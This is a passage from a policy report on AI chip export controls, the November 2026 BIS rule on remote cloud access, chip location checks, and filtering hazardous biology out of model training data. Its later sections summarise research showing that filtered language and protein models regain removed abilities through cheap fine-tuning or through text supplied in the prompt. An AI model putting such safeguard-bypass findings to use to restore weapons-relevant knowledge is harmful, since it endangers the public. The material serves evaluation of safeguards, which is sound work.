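Other estimates are similar, but they share much of the same evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk started from that central estimate and arrived at a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025. Epoch's market estimate also follows the CNAS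 method, so the agreement among the three is weak confirmation.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check on estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in Epoch's list of smuggling cases, the difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap this large is consistent with smuggling on at least the scale of the lower estimates.

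Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The shortfall does not prove that the rest went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026. The smaller cases include a plea deal over 1,776 H100s and a case involving a college student and six chips.

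Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He added in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop smuggling alone. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so American authorities are unlikely to recover them once they arrive, but a prosecution can still shut down a supplier. Epoch thinks the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow.

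These numbers allow a rough estimate of leakage, the share of blocked purchases that smuggling replaced. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were 3 percent of the world's compute, the total was about 22 million. China had obtained about 1.2 million by legal import or domestic production. If it would have held 20 percent of the total, or 4.4 million, without controls, then the controls blocked purchases of about 3.2 million, and smuggling replaced 21 percent of them. Epoch's range for smuggling would put leakage between 9 and 50 percent. The 20 percent share is an assumption, and at 15 percent the central estimate of leakage would rise to about 31 percent.

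### What the shortage prevents

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch's analysis of customs records and domestic production. Controls are only one reason for the difference. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

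Prices are better evidence that the controls limit supply. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Chinese buyers would have no reason to pay that if they could get enough chips legally or if domestic ones were as good. The applications for hundreds of thousands of H200s also suggest strong demand, regardless of Beijing's position.

Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of NVIDIA's B300 chips this year, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's newest large AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

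How effective chip controls are depends on which harm they are meant to prevent. If the aim is to limit the scale at which China can train and run leading models, every chip withheld helps, and the controls appear to have achieved much of that aim. The case for them is weaker if the aim is to keep AI away from the Chinese military. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised military systems can be dangerous while using little compute. An army with first claim on a country's chips could run such systems even in a severe shortage, so the controls would mostly deprive civilians. Developers can also do more with the chips they have as compute needs fall and as they use distillation to copy one model's abilities into another.

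### Civilian users and third countries

A country-wide restriction applies to Chinese hospitals and shops as well as to the People's Liberation Army, and there are few estimates of the harm to these civilian users. Smuggling records give some idea of which buyers the controls affect. One broker in Epoch's list arranged a $120 million order of controlled chips for a maker of electrical appliances. Sellers described other customers who wanted a few hundred chips at a time. At least some smuggled chips therefore go to ordinary businesses, and the controls must also stop some similar businesses from getting chips.

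Chip controls move much legitimate activity from China to other countries, so they destroy less of it than the number of refused sales suggests. ABC News reports that chip factories and memory suppliers have struggled to keep up with demand for AI. With supply that short, NVIDIA can usually sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell in China. This does little for Chinese users, but it affects the collateral rate for the world as a whole.

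The restrictions also burden third countries. The Diffusion Rule would have subjected buyers worldwide to American licensing because of a concern largely about China. When the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, it added six other companies in Southeast Asia. For the Netherlands, the main issue is ASML, which expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. The MATCH Act would further reduce ASML's sales to China. It would also affect products beyond AI, since one of the companies it names, Yangtze Memory Technologies, makes memory for everyday electronics.

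### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Huang has argued for years that banning chip sales to China is self-defeating. He says Chinese developers will come to depend on American chips if they can buy them, whereas a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which he valued at $50 billion. The revenue would help them improve their products and later compete abroad. ASML's chief financial officer similarly argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival chipmaking machines. Nvidia, which Huang runs, and ASML would both profit from the sales they defend.

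Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues instead that sales would boost Chinese industry and that the United States should not make them. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest in the outcome too. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee in June that the equipment controls in particular were crucial to America's lead.

The equipment controls matter because revenue helps Huawei only if it can turn the money into more or better chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies manufacturing as the first obstacle, since the equipment controls make large-scale production more expensive, and software as the second, since the programming tools for Chinese chips are buggy and poorly documented. A ban on sales gives Chinese developers a reason to use Huawei's chips and report the bugs, but it does much less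 to help Huawei manufacture the chips.

Selling chips to China would increase its supply immediately. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* compares possible exports of 700,000 to 900,000 H200s with an average estimate that Huawei could make the equivalent of 390,000 in 2026. The 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved would have added more than twice Huawei's estimated output to China's supply. Huawei plans a chip with similar performance for the end of 2027, so the restrictions on sales probably hold China back more than they help its chipmakers over the next two years. This is much less certain over ten years, because the benefits of a protected market take longer to appear.

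Huang's strategy of making China dependent on American chips can work only if Beijing accepts that dependence. But when the United States allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, China restricted both. Huang's supporters could reply that Beijing learned from the earlier US bans not to rely on American suppliers. The import restrictions alone don't show whether Beijing's reluctance came before those bans or after them.

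The months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 offer a partial test of whether bans drive buyers to domestic chips. If they do, Huawei's orders and output should have risen faster than before. But the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips reached China between April and July, with NVIDIA's B200 the most sought after. Some buyers evidently replaced the H20 with a stronger American chip. Order books would show how many turned to Huawei instead, and whether it had spare factory capacity to supply them. If Huawei was already selling everything it could make, the ban may have raised its prices and research budget but could not have raised its output much in the short run.

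The longer-term dispute depends on whether China can overcome the limits on manufacturing. Epoch expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of NVIDIA's by 2028 if Huawei can't obtain foreign memory. If Huawei does much better than that with Chinese memory and equipment, Huang and ASML will have a stronger case, particularly if customers who would otherwise have bought from NVIDIA funded those advances.

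## Can controls on computing power distinguish between users?

Export controls on chips take effect when a chip is sold, but the chip stays useful for years. The buyer can resell it to someone the original seller would have had to refuse, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate suggests that this happens on a large scale. Renting leaves another gap, because a company in Shanghai can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and copy the finished weights home without the chips leaving the location the exporter declared.

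*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) traces the growth of offshore chip rental to a gap in the licence requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in 2023 for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. The requirement did not expressly cover foreign owners who kept the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. In *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, Jacobs cites a Financial Times report that both companies trained their latest language models in leased Southeast Asian data centres. This shift had been under way since April 2025, when Washington restricted exports of the H20 chip.

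The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated China's total compute by counting Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented from foreign clouds. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute puts rented compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s out of 4.6 million in 2026 (22 percent), rising to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027 (32 percent). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* attributes similar shares to the institute, a quarter and a third.

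ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses its own model to estimate that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they make up about a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models.

These estimates are less certain than their agreement suggests. In April, ChinaTalk used an earlier model to estimate the rented share at more than a third. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attributed its wide margin of error mainly to remote access and smuggling, and argued that the US government could not learn the true figure without customer checks at cloud companies.

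### What a cloud provider knows

A cloud provider has to know how many chips a customer used, of which type and for how long, because it charges for them. Those numbers set an upper limit on the customer's computing. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used in training, so 1,000 of them running for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the EU's compute threshold. The provider can calculate this limit from the bill without looking at the customer's data or code.

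In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose using this position by giving companies that rent out large amounts of compute a know-your-customer duty like that of banks. They also argue that renting gives more control than selling, because a provider can limit each customer's compute and suspend access later, for instance if the customer turns out to be a front for a blacklisted company.

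A company that leases out chips instead of selling them can later cancel the deal. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle did this in early November 2026, cancelling a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concerns.

But suspension can't undo a finished training run, because the customer may have already copied the weights, and it requires a provider willing to lose the business. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a single technology company, probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. Oracle, as an American company, has to answer directly to American officials, but their main leverage over an operator like DayOne is its need for more American chips.

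### The rule of November 2026

The US government used that leverage in a rule it released on 16 November. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will provide "a significant volume" of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

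Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The threshold applies to each data centre, or to several linked to share work. National Law Review converts this to 758 H100s, or 223 of NVIDIA's newer B300s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, which is typical for training, 758 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a leading AI developer.

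Data centres must identify their end users, and chip sellers must obtain the results and be able to show them to BIS. These checks must cover whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving its chips.

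A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS chose these five because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. It exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American operator in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent large amounts of compute to a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved entities.

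Under the BIS text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirms happened on 19 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) instead reported that it took effect immediately on its release. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

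### How finely the rule separates customers

The rule separates customers by size and ownership, which is an improvement on a ban covering everyone in a country. Malaysian and Japanese customers of a Johor data centre can keep renting, but a large Chinese customer needs a licence. The rule is less precise among Chinese customers. A hospital group that wanted to rent 800 H100s in Singapore would face the same requirement as a military contractor. Officials will review each application and could treat the two differently, but ChinaTalk points out that BIS has published no factors for them to consider.

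The rule makes one exception based on how a customer uses the chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service displays, because BIS does not consider them an equal threat to national security. ByteDance relies on such systems for its short-video business and is also one of China's leading developers of language models. Unless officials have some way to tell recommendation from other AI work, they will have to accept a customer's own description, and the exemption could then cover much of the compute that the rule is meant to restrict.

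The five-country licence requirement distinguishes less well between users. A Malaysian university needs a licence for its chips even if it has no Chinese customers, but an American company in the same city doesn't. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments as a result, including to phone makers such as Xiaomi. Phones have little to do with renting AI compute, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually.

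The rule restricts chips that leave the United States, so by its terms it doesn't cover Chinese companies that rent computing power from the many data centres inside the country. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Otherwise, some of the demand could move to data centres in Virginia, where American officials could at least question the provider directly.

How much the rule will slow China depends mostly on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops will delay the growth of China's most advanced computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, the six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute. This estimate is for installed compute. ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on the capabilities of Chinese AI models, because their developers can also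 learn from American models through distillation. Enforcement should be easier because the activity is concentrated. Three sites in Johor have about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS used to advise companies that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but that it was still pending in early December. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, but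 Morrison Foerster calls that reading contestable.

### Megaspeed and the limits of customer checks

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose missing chips make up much of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, also rents compute to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement, reported by ETV Bharat, that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating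 whether chips were re-exported.

Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026, about two years after it began investigating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid damaging relations with China. Better customer checks would not have prevented that kind of delay.

The case also exposes a weakness in the new rule, which relies on data centres to report truthfully on their own customers. An operator willing to divert chips would presumably be willing to falsify those reports too. A chip seller can compare the reports with company registers and its own sales, but it has no power to search a building in Malaysia. Inspectors provide evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, as do devices that report a chip's location.

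### Checking where a chip is

One way to check a chip's position is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest distance = (200,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

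If the chip's reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may just have been busy.

Whether 1,000 km is accurate enough depends on how far the server is from China. The southern tip of China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a Singaporean server in 10 milliseconds is not in China. Bangkok is about 800 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip responded within about 8 milliseconds.

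Location checks are very broad, since they apply to every chip that carries them, but an honest owner loses little beyond some confidentiality. They could make smuggling much easier to detect, because a chip that stopped responding would prompt questions within days. However, they can't recover the chip, and they don't restrict who rents it, so a chip in Johor can pass every location check while training a model for a company in Shanghai.

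The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the department could choose among options such as timed signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site. A second rule, due by the same deadline, would require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be.

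Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two criticisms that don't require it. The first is that audits on a predictable schedule give a dishonest owner time to prepare, so inspectors should come at random times. The second is that the deadlines are long. The 2025 version of the bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms, while the newer text allows a year. The newer text would also give the department two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to decide whether to require them. Rehman suspects that chip industry lobbying caused the change.

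The bill was still pending in early December 2026, but Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost any measure attached to the annual defence bill, because he wants its military spending.

Chipmakers object to the cost of compliance and to the security risk. NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building back doors and kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. His argument is strong against remote kill switches, since anyone who gained control of one could shut down data centres around the world. It is weaker against timed signals, which don't require the ability to disable a chip. Foreign buyers may not trust that distinction. In July 2025, while Congress was considering an earlier version of the bill, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, which the company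 denied existed.

NVIDIA has since moved closer to the position of the bill's supporters. On 30 November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, it announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its technology to track the location of advanced chips. The company would now struggle to argue that tracking is impractical. But the announcement covers only some foreign providers, and NVIDIA sells chips to the companies it would be monitoring. It also came in the week that Congress was due to question NVIDIA's chief executive about diverted chips, and once that attention faded, the company could abandon a voluntary policy more easily than a legal duty.

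### Recognising the type of work

Different kinds of computing leave different traces, which can indicate what a chip is doing even though the customer's identity and the chip's location do not. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange results at regular intervals, so their power use rises and falls together and the network between them is constantly busy. Chips running a model to answer users' questions work in smaller groups, and their load follows demand through the day. Traditional recommender systems spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables, which puts more load on a chip's memory than on its arithmetic units.

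*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could use such traces to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute each has used. Providers already have most of this information, and it is not confidential in the way a customer's data or code is.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert measured the electricity use of one rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran standard scientific programs. They could identify particular programs from the power data alone, with precision (the share of identifications that were correct) and recall (the share of a program's runs that were found) of up to 95 percent.

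That experiment was much simpler than policing a commercial cloud, because the programs were known in advance and nobody was trying to disguise them. A cloud provider would have to recognise new software from customers who might have reason to mislead it.

AI work is also becoming harder to sort by type. Developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training rewards the good ones. Much of the computing goes into producing answers, so a training run can look like inference. Newer recommender systems use the transformer design from language models, which blurs the distinction BIS's exemption depends on.

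Classification errors matter because honest customers greatly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose cloud companies run 2,000 large jobs that customers describe as recommender systems, and 20 of them are really training language models. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the false descriptions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the true ones would flag 19 of the 20, along with 99 honest jobs. Its precision would be about 16 percent, which is high enough for deciding whom to question but far too low for cutting customers off automatically.

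Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of work. Officials could use it to decide which customers to examine more closely, but they would still have to find out what those customers intend.

### Costs in privacy, trade secrets and government power

Each of these tools gives someone new information. Under the November rule, the chip seller receives details of who owns a data centre's customers and must be able to give them to BIS. Usage records are more sensitive because they can show that a company has started a large training run and roughly how big the model will be, which competitors would want to know. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop their own AI models while renting machines to rival developers. They already hold billing data about those rivals, but a duty to analyse it would give them a reason to look more closely. With a location register for every exported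 chip, the American government, and anyone who broke into its files, could see how much computing power each allied country has and where.

Most customers would lose much less if the checks applied only above a threshold. Egan and Heim want the threshold to change as technology advances, so that it covers the most advanced development but not ordinary customers. The November threshold is low by that standard. Even so, ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects only about a hundred additional licence applications a year. The checks affect many more customers, because a data centre operator has to ask every customer who owns it to find the Chinese-owned ones.

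The rule also gives officials wide discretion. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS says it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system. A country whose hospitals and banks run on American chips would find such threats hard to resist, including in disputes unrelated to AI.

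Identity checks on large customers seem worth these drawbacks, because they use information that providers mostly need anyway and a wrongly suspected customer can clear its name with documents. Location checks are also defensible if they can only report where a chip is. Analysing usage is easiest to justify when an identity check has already raised a specific doubt, for example about a company that claims the recommender exemption but also develops language models. Remote shutdown is much harder to justify, because it would stop everything a chip was doing, whoever was using it. A mistaken or malicious order could interrupt a hospital's work.

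## Can filtering training data remove one ability and spare the rest?

A developer that doesn't want a model to know about nerve agents can look for training documents on that subject and leave them out. Chip controls can't be targeted this way because nobody can tell from a chip what its owner will train on it. If filtering works, training data is an exception to the rule that upstream controls are blunt.

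However, data in bulk may be the hardest input to control. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, give three reasons: one developer's use of a text leaves it just as useful to others, copying it costs almost nothing, and it is hard to keep people from using material that is already on the web. Models can also write new training text, called synthetic data. Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that this could weaken controls on both data and compute. For example, a developer that has lost access to a source might train on the output of a model that had already learned from it.

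Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose controls on particular data and the companies that handle it. Vendors would check their customers, developers would report on their datasets, and the owners of sensitive collections would secure them better. Producers could hide markers in their files that reveal unauthorised use. Developers would also filter hazardous material out of their training data. Several teams have since tested this by training the same model with and without a filter.

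### Removing a subject from a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list based on about 24,000 specialist papers. Documents with two or more of those terms went to a small language model that the team had trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

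A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.42 percent of the main training data. For the last phase of training, which uses a smaller and better selection of text, the strict filter removed 9.36 percent of the documents and the two-step filter removed 4.96 percent. The second step therefore cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list had caught, which shows that the strict filter is imprecise in which documents it removes.

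The resulting models lost much less than those figures suggest. The team used a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25 percent, and trained the unfiltered model until it reached 50 percent. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer without reading them, and made a second version in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss in subjects other than biology. A likely reason is that an ordinary fact about cells appears in many documents, so a model can learn it from those that remain, while a specialised fact appears in only a few.

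Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model whose size they describe only as medium. Its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin above chance. They found no significant loss in prose, coding, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology, though stricter settings began to reduce performance in chemistry and biology. They didn't test whether later training would restore the missing knowledge.

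That effect is much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps partly because Anthropic's unfiltered model knew little to begin with. The experiment also showed that it is hard to choose the right documents to remove. One classifier did best in the team's preliminary tests on AI-written documents, but when the team added it as a second check on real training data, the model ended up knowing slightly more about weapons than it did with no filter.

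A filter can also remove parts of a document. A document-level filter has to keep or drop a whole article about growing lettuce without soil, even if only one sentence mentions salmonella. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid only the unwanted tokens. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while sparing biology, the most closely related subject. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

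Filtering had more effect on larger models. With token filtering, the largest model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their ability in biology and did not measurably reduce it in other sciences.

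Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument". Their classifier detects text about medicine, which doesn't fully overlap with the text that makes a model better at medicine. They also expect filtering to be hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. For models that a developer keeps on its own servers, they suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users an unfiltered one.

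Companies disclose little about the filters they use. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large developers were "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

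### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on the material that was filtered out. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after the main training run. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text gave the filtered models no additional hazardous knowledge, but it soon wore away circuit-breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

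Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for an attack of ten thousand steps costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think high-quality hazardous text would be harder to get, and point out that their dataset and test questions, which are fairly harmless stand-ins, cost more than $200,000 to produce. If they are right, filtering an open-weight model's training data protects mainly against people who can't get the removed text.

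A user can also supply the missing information in the request itself. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Circuit-breaking prevented this, but none of the safeguards the team tried, alone or combined, withstood further training and supplied text together.

This weakness matters more as chatbots come with web search, because the model can then fetch the missing page. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the page without the model, so the extra help would be limited. That seems right for a simple fact but is less convincing for a difficult paper, which a novice may need explained. The same weakness could be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company could keep sensitive reference material in a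 separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users.

### Viruses left out of biological models

Filtering should work well for models trained on DNA or protein sequences, because biological databases record which organism each sequence came from, so developers don't have to guess what the data is about, as they might with text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Another model, ESM3-open, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. It became much worse at predicting how mutations change viral proteins, but hardly worse for other proteins.

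Maiwald and colleagues report that a different team later trained Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. It is unknown how much of the filter's effect this reversed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved 99 percent as much as those trained with them at predicting mutation effects in non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much for viral proteins, with a margin of error from 13 to 60 percent. The damage was mostly to predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the only one for which the researchers could be confident of any loss in predicting mutation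 effects. In this report's terms, the filter had a very low collateral rate but an uncertain reach, because removing every known viral protein clearly weakened the model's predictions for only one viral family.

The effect was also easy to reverse. Further training on the removed proteins restored the largest model for $47 to $79 of chip time, though it slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins. Larger models cost more to restore, but never enough to deter a serious attacker.

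Other developers are free to train on the data that Evo 2 left out. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses, only 0.2 percent of which infect humans, and judges the model's risk to be low. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models that were trained on human pathogens, but argues that they are much less risky than Evo because they analyse sequences and don't generate new ones. Both judgements may be sound, but each team was assessing its own models. The exclusions also hinder legitimate research. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* lists biosafety among the reasons why virologists have made limited use of general biological models.

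### Access tiers for hazardous data

Restricting the data at its source would limit every developer, including those that choose not to filter. Bloomfield and colleagues propose in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Science, February 2026) that governments and research funders limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data and keep almost everything else open. They sort datasets into Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each could help a model acquire dangerous abilities, and each level adds controls to the one below. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, which would treat such data much as hospitals treat sensitive health records.

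The controls concentrate on new data because nobody can recall sequences that laboratories around the world have already downloaded. Restricting data from experiments that link changes in a virus to changes in its behaviour is more promising, since the experiments are expensive and much of the data future models would need does not exist yet. Jaime Yassif of NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects very large datasets of this kind in the coming years. She also favours tiers, but considers it an open question whether they should cover only human pathogens or a wider range of biology. A wider range would cover more of the danger but hinder many more scientists.

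*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author who admires the proposal, describes its most obvious drawback. In January 2020, vaccine developers started work within days of the virus's genome being posted online. A vetting process that took even a few weeks would have hurt them badly. Restricting only experimental data would have done less harm than restricting the genome, and an exemption for emergencies could reduce the harm further if officials recognised the emergency in time.

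NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers for the tools as well, matching checks on who may use each tool to its level of risk. This works while the tool stays on its owner's servers. Data tiers are better suited to models that developers intend to publish, although there is little evidence for them. According to BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls*, nobody is doing the empirical work that would show whether data tiers cause a meaningful delay. The filtering experiments offer some support for them, because the attacks that needed few resources all relied on access to the removed data.

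### Consent, copyright and deletion

Most existing law on training data deals with privacy, copyright and discrimination, and protects the people the data describes or the people who created it. Hausenloy and colleagues treat their subject as separate from this law. A dataset can comply with all of these laws and still teach a model how to make a weapon.

Consent rules such as the Illinois biometric law protect people's privacy. Ai2's *Data Governance Resources for Foundation Models* recommends that developers respect opt-out signals, mask personal details and remove people's data on request. It lists a website where people can search a large image dataset for their own pictures and opt out. These practices also limit what a finished model can reveal. Researchers extracted pieces of training data from ChatGPT in 2023, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats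 a model as a container of data. Companies that send confidential files to an AI service often rely on contracts that forbid the provider to train on them. None of these measures applies to a published virology paper, because it contains no personal data and its authors wanted people to read it.

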